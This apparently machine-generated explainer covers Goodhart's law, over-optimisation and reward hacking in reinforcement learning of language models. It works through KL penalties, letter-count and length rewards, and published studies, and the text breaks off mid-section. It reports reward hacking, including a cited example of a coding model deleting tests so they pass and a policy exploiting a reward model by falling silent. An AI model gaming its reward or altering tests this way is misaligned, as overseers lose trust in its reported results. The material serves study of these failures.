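# Goodhart's law and narrow rewards in language models: following a rule versus writing coherently

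## Background: how a language model is trained on a reward

Goodhart's law is the adage from economics that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. For example, when a developer trains a language model to increase one easily counted feature of its text, such as how often a letter appears, the count can rise while the writing stops making sense. Milder versions of this problem occur with rewards that developers use in practice, such as programs that check a word limit or models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

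### From next-token probabilities to rewarded text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text so far it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

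To generate text, the program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is", and the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.1, "and" a probability of 0.4 after "cold", and "wet" a probability of 0.25 after "cold and". The model would continue with "cold and wet" with probability 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.01, or about once in a hundred tries.

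The model first learns the probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token in text that often runs to 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on training models from human feedback. Pretraining makes the model fluent, but it still only continues text, so developers next train it on examples of questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from a score, usually comes after that.

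The loop is short. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring program or a second model gives each response a number, and an update then makes the high scorers more probable and the low scorers less so. Ronald Williams published the basic version in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and O'Reilly's *REINFORCE*, a textbook chapter, describes it in just those terms. In symbols, with π for the model, x for the prompt, y for the response, r for the score and b for a baseline such as the average score, the update moves the model's parameters in the direction

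$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose four responses score 2, 5, 5 and 8. The average is 5, so training makes the last response more probable, with a weight of +3, and the first less probable, with a weight of −3. The middle two stay roughly as probable as they were. The score is the only measure of a response's quality in this calculation, so if the response that scored 8 has a clumsy second sentence, that sentence becomes more probable along with the rest.

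A newspaper might train a model to summarise its articles in at most fifty words. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible summaries of a given article. The *reference model* is a copy the engineers froze just before reinforcement learning began. Its summaries may be too long, but they read as ordinary English. The *proxy reward* is the number the training program computes, here 1 for a summary of fifty words or fewer, even an empty one, and 0 for anything longer. *True quality* is what the newspaper wanted, a short summary that tells readers what the article reported.

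A word counter is a verifiable reward, one where a program can check the response. For vaguer goals, such as helpfulness, developers ask people to choose between pairs of responses and train a reward model to predict their choices. That reward is also a proxy. According to Lambert, even a well-trained reward model is only correlated with what satisfies users.

### KL divergence: how far the policy has moved

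Reinforcement learning changes a distribution, so it helps to have a number for how much it has changed. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the policy and the reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the original model is the average logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become, taken over the responses the policy now writes. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

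Imagine a prompt with only two possible responses, "Yes" and "Sure". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy writes "Sure" nine times in ten. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

If the policy always wrote "Sure", its KL divergence from the reference model would rise only to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it always wrote a response that the reference model produces one time in a thousand, the divergence would be much larger, at ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

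The value of this divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so calling it a distance, as people often do, is loose. Swapping the two distributions in the example changes the value from 0.368 to 0.511. The divergence also grows with length, because the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. A response of a hundred tokens that averages 0.368 nats per token has a total divergence of about 37 nats.

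The KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad. Given the same probabilities, a shift from "Sure" to "Yes" would also give 0.368 nats, and so would a shift from a polite answer to a rude one. Developers still use the divergence heavily, most often by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward (the KL penalty) to keep the policy near ordinary language.

### Measuring whether text is coherent

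A coherent text is grammatical, its parts fit together, and it responds to the prompt. These qualities are hard to quantify, and every way of measuring them has a known flaw.

The cheapest way is to ask how probable the text is under some other language model. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) gives a formula that goes by the name of coherence outright: the average log-probability of the generated tokens given the prompt, under a separate model. Perplexity is the same sort of average turned into a more readable number:

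$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

For "cold and wet" above, the perplexity is about 4.6, as if the model had been choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens at each step. Gibberish gets a high perplexity, but a lower perplexity does not always mean better text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had GPT-2 continue web documents using different rules for picking tokens, then compared the results with what people had written.

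| How the text came about | Perplexity | Texts stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Always the most probable next token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (keeps the 16 most probable drafts) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Drawn from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Drawn from the top 95% of probability | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The most probable texts were the worst. Given an opening about unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. This happens because each time a phrase repeats, the model gives the next repetition a higher probability, so a text stuck in a loop scores higher and higher on likelihood. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), by Sean Welleck and colleagues, reports the same problem in another model. When that model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the word sequences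 in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing, rather than the lowest possible.

The problem also occurs in models newer than GPT-2. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make newer models write about a chosen topic, then compared perplexity with fluency scores from a model judge. The rank correlation was zero. One model, pushed towards carrots, repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" again and again, which is very predictable and so has low perplexity. Some high-perplexity sentences were just original. A crude measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, did much better, with a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. The carrot sentence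 has six different words out of ten, and ten copies of it have six out of a hundred. That result depends on the sample, in which the damaged text was mostly repetitive, and the measure would not detect nonsense that uses varied words.

Low perplexity can also mean that a text is bland. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), GPT-5.4 rewrote people's personal narratives, and the average perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7. The originals were already coherent, and perplexity fell because the rewrites were more typical.

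Averaging can also hide individual errors. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for a wide class of models, if a model copies one long enough sequence correctly and confidently, there is another that it copies wrongly, with a perplexity arbitrarily close to that of the correct copy. The test case compared a long row of zeros with the same row ending in a one. The model gets the last digit wrong, but one error among thousands of digits hardly changes the mean. Similarly, in a thousand-token text with a perplexity of 10, replacing one ordinary token with one that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity to only about 10.1, even if the replaced word was a "not" that the whole argument depended on.

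Human raters catch that sort of thing, but they are expensive. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared pairs of responses on five criteria and wrote down their reasons. Each pair took 12 minutes on average, at 25 dollars an hour, so about 5 dollars a pair. One such comparison for each of 100,000 prompts, roughly the scale of the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, would cost half a million dollars. Quicker ratings are cheaper, but raters also differ in what they count as a difference. On translations of the same instructions, the Hindi annotators judged 2.5% of pairs equally natural and the French annotators 95.1%. That gap probably reflects the raters' thresholds more than the responses. Holtzman and colleagues also point out that someone who grades texts one at a time cannot see that a model has started writing the same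 text every time.

Model judges, which are language models instructed to grade other models' output, are therefore popular. The evidence on them is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Macocco and colleagues compared their judge's fluency scores with human scores on a scale of 0 to 2. The scores matched in 1,004 of 1,188 cases and differed by two points in only 15.

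Model judges do worse on finer comparisons. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges, none newer than 2025. The best matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time, compared with 47.7% for answering "tie" every time. Ten of the twelve chose the longer response more often than people did, and judges also favoured the response shown first and responses from their own model family. Length seems to be a particular weakness. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with raw length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. A model judge can therefore detect collapsed text reasonably well, but is less reliable for deciding which of two competent answers is better written, especially when one is longer.

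### Goodhart's law, over-optimisation and reward hacking

Among the texts that people and models ordinarily write, high likelihood is correlated with good grammar. But beam search looks for the text with the highest likelihood, and this leads it to produce repetitive loops that are unlike ordinary texts.

Charles Goodhart, who worked for many years at the Bank of England, noticed the pattern in monetary policy. During the economic disturbances of 1973–74, statistical relationships that policy-makers relied on broke down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities they had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He later said he meant it as "a humorous, throwaway line", in an account reproduced in the blog post *Goodhart's Law* (2018). The version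 most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about university audits: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

An explainer from Lancaster University gives the example of a government that wants to slow population growth. The government notices that weddings involve rings, so it restricts the sale of rings. But people marry without rings, and they have children whether or not they marry.

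The older wording is more useful here because it refers to a regularity that held before anyone relied on it. In the newspaper's case, the regularity might be that the reference model's shorter summaries are mostly decent. That may not hold for the summaries a policy writes after thousands of updates that reward only shortness.

*Over-optimisation* is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings higher true quality. In a typical run, true quality rises for a while and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the same turning point for metrics in general, where further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas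 an over-optimised policy does well on new prompts by the proxy, but the proxy is no longer a good measure of true quality.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Calvin University's course notes, *Training Pipeline*, give the example of a coding model that is rewarded for passing tests and deletes the tests. A hack can appear early in a run, before quality has risen at all. Over-optimisation commonly happens through reward hacking, so the two terms often describe the same run.

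In an ordinary training failure, a bug or an unstable setting damages the model, or the model never learns the task, and the proxy reward stalls or drops. Both this kind of failure and over-optimisation can produce nonsense text. Lambert mentions a very large KL divergence as a possible sign of a bug or a broken model, but optimising for reward can also move a policy far from the reference model. The reward curve is a better clue. If the text has become incoherent while the proxy reward is still rising, the optimiser is working as designed, which points to over-optimisation.

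## A worked example: rewarding a model for using one letter

Suppose a program gives a response one point for every letter "e", so "The weather today is cold" scores 3. A developer might use it for a word game in which the model should write readable prose with many e's. The count is the proxy reward, while true quality also includes readability, which the program ignores. Ordinary English scores about 12 points per hundred letters.

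### The best policy without a penalty

The model earns one point for each "e" in its response. Responses are limited to 100 letters, because otherwise adding an "e" would always raise the score and there would be no best response. Training maximises the expected reward, which is the average score of the responses weighted by their probabilities. This average can reach 100 only if every response the model gives scores 100. Only a string of 100 e's does, so the best policy writes that string every time, whatever the prompt. A policy that wrote it 99% of the time, and otherwise gave a sensible answer with 12 e's, would average 99.12 points. It could still gain 0.88 points by always writing the e's.

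Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They argue that it would happen even with a perfect reward, because the optimal policy would always give the single best response. In the letter example, distribution collapse leaves the model with only one response, which is nonsense because the reward is bad.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective without a penalty does not refer to the original model. Training starts from that model, which is fluent, so the text may well stay readable in a short run, but fluent text earns no extra reward.

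### The best policy with a KL penalty

The KL penalty puts the reference model back into the objective. Leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short, the policy now maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The strength β works as a price: each nat of divergence costs β points of reward. A few lines of algebra give the best policy exactly. First, write both terms as one sum over responses:

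$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a proper distribution, π*:

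$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta), \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term of J is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals π*. So π* maximizes J.

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(1/β) for every "e" in the response, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1, each "e" raises a response's probability relative to the others by a factor of about 2.7. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4.

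Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs using evidence. The reference model is the prior, which describes how plausible each response was to begin with. The factor exp(r(y)/β) represents the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In their derivation the reward is never positive, so that its exponential can serve as a probability. In the letter example, subtracting 100 from every score meets this condition without changing π*, and each letter other than "e" then lowers the score by one point.

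We can sample from π* exactly by repeatedly drawing responses from the reference model, keeping each with probability exp((r − 100)/β) and discarding the rest. With β = 1, a typical response with 12 e's is kept with probability exp(−88), or about 6 in 10³⁹, which is one reason to train a policy instead of filtering responses this way.

On this reading, β determines how strongly the reward counts as evidence that a response is good. When β is small, each "e" counts as strong evidence. Applying Bayes' rule doesn't test whether e's are evidence of anything, so a developer who supplies irrelevant evidence still gets a confident posterior.

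The Bayesian view also separates two kinds of failure. The target distribution π* may be bad, or training may fail to reach a good target. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account is of limited help in choosing settings for a real run. It also doesn't explain why other researchers found in practice that reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### Three possible responses

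Here is an invented case. The reference model answers a prompt in exactly 100 letters, and its answers fall into three groups.

| Response | Number of e's | Log-probability under the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 12 | about 0 |
| Fluent prose rich in e's | 25 | −20 |
| "eeee…" | 100 | −200 |

A log-probability of about 0 means that the reference model writes ordinary prose practically every time. At −20, it writes e-rich prose about twice in a billion tries. At −200, it effectively never writes the string of e's.

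Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* gives each group a value of log π_ref + r/β, and the group with the highest value is the most likely under π*. The three values change with β as follows.

| β | Ordinary prose | E-rich prose | "eeee…" | What the best policy writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | −100 | Ordinary prose, 99.9% of the time |
| 0.5 | 24 | 30 | 0 | E-rich prose, 99.8% of the time |
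| 0.4 | 30 | 42.5 | 50 | "eeee…", 99.9% of the time |

E-rich prose has 13 more e's than ordinary prose and a penalty 20 nats larger, so it scores higher when 13/β exceeds 20, or β is below 0.65. The string of e's has 75 more e's than e-rich prose and a penalty another 180 nats larger, so it scores highest when β is below 75/180, or about 0.42.

The average score rises from about 12 to 25 to 100 as β falls. True quality rises at first, because the developer wanted readable prose with plenty of e's, and then falls sharply. If the developer would be happy with 25 e's, the rule requires a divergence of at least about 20 nats, because no policy among these three groups can reach that number every time with less. The other 180 nats come from over-optimisation and only raise the count further.

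The change is also abrupt. The best policy writes "eeee…" 19% of the time at β = 0.42 and 95% of the time at β = 0.41. A developer who lowered the penalty gradually, checking the text at each setting, would get very little warning.

The middle range exists only because the example makes gibberish so improbable. If the log-probability of "eeee…" were −100 instead of −200, then as β decreases, gibberish would overtake ordinary prose at β = 0.88, well before e-rich prose could at 0.65. No value of β would then make the best policy mostly write what the developer wanted. With the other numbers unchanged, the middle range appears only when the log-probability of gibberish is below about −135 nats.

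Real repetition may well incur little KL penalty, given the self-reinforcing loops that Holtzman and colleagues found. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) reports a similar effect. The experiment trained the model Mixtral to play a teacher in a conversation, with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode. The policy exploited the reward model by settling into a pattern where both teacher and student stayed silent. Most of the divergence came at the switch into silence, and continuing the silence added little. Similarly, the first few e's of "eeee…" might account for most of its divergence.

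### Capping the reward

Suppose the program stops counting at 25. Ordinary prose still scores 12, but e-rich prose and gibberish ("eeee…") both score 25. Their r/β is therefore equal for any β, and e-rich prose stays 180 nats ahead. Even at β = 0.01, e-rich prose has the highest value, at 2,480, compared with 2,300 for gibberish and 1,200 for ordinary prose. Gibberish has a higher value than ordinary prose only when β is below 0.065.

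The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that, among responses with equal reward, the best policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities. The KL divergence has two parts: how much the policy changes the frequency of each score, and how much it changes the mix of responses within each score. The reward depends only on the frequency of each score. Changing the mix increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so the best policy keeps the reference model's mix. If the reference model gives prose more probability than gibberish among texts with at least 25 e's, the best policy does too.

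A cap helps only if it is low enough for good prose to reach. With a cap of 60, "eeee…" again scores 35 points more than e-rich prose, and it wins below β ≈ 0.19. The cap also needs a penalty to work. With a cap of 25 and β at zero, both score 25 points, so a policy that drifted into gibberish would lose no reward by staying there. Even a tiny penalty changes the optimum under this cap, but it gives no protection when the reward is uncapped.

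### Counts, frequencies and thresholds

Without the 100-letter limit, an easier way to raise the count would be to write more. A thousand letters of ordinary prose contain about 120 e's, more than the 100-letter string of gibberish. Longer answers can also require little departure from the reference model, because the policy mainly has to change when it stops and can leave its choice of words much as it was. Rewarding an uncapped count would therefore probably make the text longer before it made it stranger.

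Length has a similar effect on more sophisticated-looking rewards. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) studied reward models trained on human preferences and found that much of the improvement in score came from longer outputs. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the quality gains from preference training. Evaluators in those settings did tend to prefer longer answers, but the rest of what the reward model had learned seems to have added little.

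Scoring the share of letters that are e's removes the gain from length, but it lets very short answers score highly. "Here" scores 50%, "Bee" 67% and "Eee" 100%. A string of three e's is also far more probable than a string of a hundred, so the KL penalty discourages it less. For texts of 100 letters, the gap between ordinary prose and pure e's was 88 points as a count but is only 0.88 as a share, so β would have to be a hundred times smaller to have the same effect. If a developer switched from counts to shares and kept β at 0.5, training would barely change the model's text.

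A threshold reward gives one point for at least 25 e's and zero otherwise. Like a capped count, it gives nothing extra for e's beyond the target. However, 24 e's score the same as none, so training gets no signal until the policy happens to write a passing response. If that happens twice in a billion tries, then in practice every response scores zero and no update favours one over another. A capped count avoids this because each "e" up to the twenty-fifth adds to the reward.

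Training finds passing responses when they are rare but not absent. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs of 100 training steps in which a small Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a reward if the story contained a particular word. Each run used a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
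|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Training for "Tuesday" also raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Prime Intellect suggests that the model had moved from atmospheric fairy tales to more specific adventure stories, where a day of the week fits better. Training for "copper" changed almost nothing else, because a forest story can easily include a copper key. The formula for π* predicts something like this, since the best policy favours whole stories that contain the word, along with whatever else those stories tend to contain. Even a threshold reward therefore has side effects, and their size depends on how naturally the required feature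 fits the text.

Few published runs reward a single character, and the clearest is a teaching exercise. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, has students train a model on a reward that counts full stops. According to the unofficial companion notes, arena-in-12-weeks' *PPO and RLHF*, a model trained without a KL penalty learns to write "U.S.", "Python 2.7.12" and short, choppy sentences, until the text no longer reads like language. With the penalty, the notes say, the score can rise while the text still resembles the starting model's.

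The notes describe these outcomes in words, without scores, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is. But the kinds of text match the invented example. "U.S." and version numbers are normal English that happens to contain many full stops, like the fluent prose with 25 e's, and the fragments correspond to the gibberish.

### Writing without the letter "e"

Writers have long done the opposite in lipograms, texts that leave out a letter altogether. The best-known one in English is *Gadsby*, a 1939 novel of over 50,000 words in which Ernest Vincent Wright avoided "e", apart from a few slips. Georges Perec also avoided "e" in his French novel *La Disparition* (1969), and Gilbert Adair kept to the restriction when he translated it into English.

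A ban is a threshold because the text either contains the letter or doesn't. Korbak and colleagues discuss the equivalent case of a chatbot that must never swear. The ideal target gives forbidden responses a probability of zero and leaves the others in their original proportions, so it doesn't favor degenerate text.

The strictness of a ban, in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reference model would obey it by chance. As a very rough guide, if each letter were an independent draw, a hundred letters would avoid "e" with probability 0.88¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in a million, which is 13 nats. Banning "u", which makes up 3.6% of English text, would come to only about 4 nats.

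The direct way to ban a letter is to remove every token containing it from the model's vocabulary before the model picks each token. Roush, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *Most Language Models can be Poets too*, tested such a filter on a new dataset of prose without "e". The filter did strictly better than fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired text) alone. They also found that most language models still wrote compelling text under heavy restrictions.

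A filter enforces the ban perfectly because it makes the banned tokens unavailable, but it doesn't quite produce the ideal target. It works one token at a time, without accounting for what can come later. A model might write "at this point in" before the filter blocks "time", the usual next word. The ideal target would have made the phrase less likely from the start, because few of its continuations follow the rule.

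Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Gatsby without the 'E'*, measured how a ban on the letter "e" affects a whole book. They rewrote F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* (47,094 words) with three language models and two crude baselines. They fine-tuned the Llama models on paraphrases and filtered their vocabulary. For T5, a small older model, they also added a training penalty for words with "e" and a term to keep the meaning close to the original. All the methods removed every "e". The similarity scores in the table come from a program that compares the meaning of two texts and gives 1 for an exact match.

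| Version | Similarity to the original | Grammar mistakes per paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald's text | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Every "e" deleted | 0.61 | 29.26 |
| Synonyms from a dictionary | 0.67 | 24.85 |
| T5 | 0.69 | 10.39 |
| Llama 2 | 0.65 | 16.40 |
| Llama 3 | 0.71 | 1.08 |

Llama 3's text scored slightly better than Fitzgerald's in the grammar column, but the researchers had already corrected it with the same grammar checker. In a test on the first 200 paragraphs, skipping this correction and the other final edits raised the error count from 0.88 to 2.37. That is still far below the counts for the other methods, so most of the improvement seems real.

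The meaning survived less well. A similarity of 0.71 is not far above the 0.61 from just deleting the letter. In the novel's opening, the narrator's father advises him to remember, before criticising anyone, that other people haven't had his advantages. In the Llama 3 version, the narrator gives the advice himself, and it ends "you had not had as much luck as you had". That clause is grammatical and contains no "e", but it makes no sense. Balasubramanian and colleagues also report that characters change gender and that the story becomes disjointed between paragraphs.

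With the filter but no fine-tuning, similarity on the first 200 paragraphs fell from 0.69 to 0.30 and grammar mistakes rose to about 26 per paragraph. This is compatible with Roush and colleagues' result, since a filter can beat fine-tuning alone and still work better with fine-tuning added.

The researchers then banned other letters and combinations of letters. Banning any one of the 16 least common letters, up to "u", made little difference to similarity, and mistakes stayed below two per paragraph. Similarity fell steadily as the banned letters became more common, and it was no better than noise once they made up around 40% of all the characters in English text. With all five vowels banned, the model produced long strings of brackets.

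The rule itself caused those brackets, though they look like over-optimisation. English without "a", "e", "i", "o" or "u" has almost no words left, so even the best possible response is close to gibberish. Banning only "e" still allows coherent writing, as Wright and Perec showed with their novels, though it takes a skilled writer. At least part of what *Gatsby* lost therefore came from the models and the method. The best of the three models was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably lose less.

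### A length reward that ended in random numbers

Ishan Mukherjee's *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes another attempt to train a model on a simple writing rule. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, had to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. A summary scored 0 if it had exactly 20 characters and lost a point for every character above or below that. Mukherjee included a KL penalty with β = 0.001. Less than 1% of the way through the first pass over the data, the model was answering every post with random numbers that ran to the 256-token limit.

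The model then stayed there because of how GRPO, the training method, uses rewards. It compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, eight in this run. Once all eight summaries had the same length, they all had the same reward, so none was above or below the average. Only the KL penalty still gave the updates a direction.

Mukherjee calls this reward hacking, which would require the reward to have gone up. A response of 256 characters scores −236. If the model started with two-sentence summaries of about 150 characters, which score −130, the reward fell. If it started by rambling until it ran out of tokens, the reward rose, because 256 tokens of English are about a thousand characters and score roughly −980. The second case is plausible because Qwen splits numbers into single digits, which makes digits one of the shortest ways to fill 256 tokens.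 But Mukherjee reports only that the reward went flat early on, which doesn't show whether it had risen or fallen.

Either way, the run ended far from the best available score. An empty summary would have scored −20, 216 points better than the random numbers.

The best policy for this reward would also have produced fairly readable summaries. All summaries of exactly 20 characters score 0, so, as with the capped letter count, the best policy keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model. "My dog ate my lunch." has 20 characters and is far more natural than 20 random digits. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the target was reasonable but training failed to reach it, perhaps with a small gain in reward on the way. The run is therefore poor evidence for over-optimisation.

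The KL penalty did little to restore normal text. After the collapse, the measured divergence fell to about 0.05 nats per token, or around 13 nats for a full response. That is low for a page of random digits, and it fits the earlier finding that starting a simple pattern adds much more divergence than continuing it. With β at 0.001, the penalty for a full response was only 0.013 points.

A coding error is an unlikely explanation. A user noticed in the forum thread *Help understanding GRPO quick start in docs* that an early version of the example Mukherjee adapted had the wrong sign on the reward, so longer text earned more reward. Mukherjee's code has the correct sign. With the wrong sign, a model would also have earned more reward by writing ordinary words, which have more characters per token than digits do.

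A model can train on the same kind of reward without collapsing. In *Practical Exercise*, part of a Hugging Face course on language models, mlabonne used a target of 50, an even smaller model and a limit of 96 tokens. The reward did move towards 0, which mlabonne takes as a good sign that the model was learning to write text of the correct length. The exercise gives that length as 50 tokens, but its code counts characters, so a model with a perfect score would write only about a dozen tokens.

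## Why qualities the reward does not measure get worse

Training with a letter counter may make a model's writing less coherent, even though the counter doesn't penalise coherence. In the experiments in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on rewards with exploitable flaws created failures that the starting model didn't have. Among the samples where training had raised the proxy reward, a separate correctness check rejected an even larger share than in the results as a whole. These findings contradict what the paper describes as a common expectation, that an imperfect reward may fail to improve a model but shouldn't make it worse.

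Coherence can fall because the rewarded feature leaves less room for it, because a correlation that held in ordinary text no longer holds in unusual text, or because selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score.

### Competition for limited room

A response of a hundred letters has a hundred places to fill, and each one that goes to an extra "e" is no longer free for the letter that a sensible word would need. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a general model of this kind of trade-off. The designer cares about L attributes of the world, and true quality U rises with every one of them. The proxy reward depends on only some of the attributes, and it rises with each of those. A constraint limits the possible combinations:

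$$C(s_1, \dots, s_L) \le 0$$

C increases with every attribute, so improving anything uses up some of the room. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if optimisation settles at some point, every unrewarded attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose coherence is unrewarded and still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would make room to increase a rewarded attribute. That would raise the proxy reward, so the optimiser had not yet reached the point where the proxy reward is highest. This argument holds even though the reward never penalises coherence.

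An attribute may still be tolerable at its minimum. The main theorem gives the conditions for a real loss. It assumes that, for any level of true quality, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true quality down to any given level, however low, provided that some unrewarded attribute can fall low enough. If the assumption fails, there is an incomplete proxy that an optimiser can push to its limit while quality keeps returning to an acceptable level.

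When the assumption holds, the reason is usually diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True quality is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, so their squares already add up to 100.

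| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the trade is worthwhile, because a small cut in diversity allows a large gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with an attribute's *sensitivity*, the quality it adds per unit of room. Revenue's sensitivity starts at 0.5 and diversity's at about 0.07. At 5 they are equal, and every trade beyond that point reduces quality. The last step in the table adds 0.14 to the proxy reward and takes 2 points from the unrewarded attributes.

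The loss in this example is mild because the unrewarded attributes can't fall below zero. Coherence in text also has a floor, since a response can't be less coherent than complete gibberish. But for most purposes gibberish is far worse than what the reference model writes, so the loss can be serious even though it is limited. The theorem describes only where full optimisation ends, not how much training it takes to get there.

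### Correlations that fail in unusual text

In ordinary essays, words such as "therefore" and "because" probably appear more often when the reasoning is connected. A reward that counted these words might improve a model's essays a little at first, but a text with "therefore" in every clause would get the highest score.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives a numerical example in which a model has three possible outputs for a prompt. Each output has an acceptability, which is the probability that it is good enough, and a score for a spurious feature that raters happened to favour. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

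| Output | Probability before training | Acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the average acceptability is 0.743, and the reward looks like a good guide because its correlation with acceptability is 0.88. The third output has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability, but it is too rare to lower the correlation much. A policy that only maximises reward would write that output every time, and its average acceptability would be 0.4.

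The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the stages in between.

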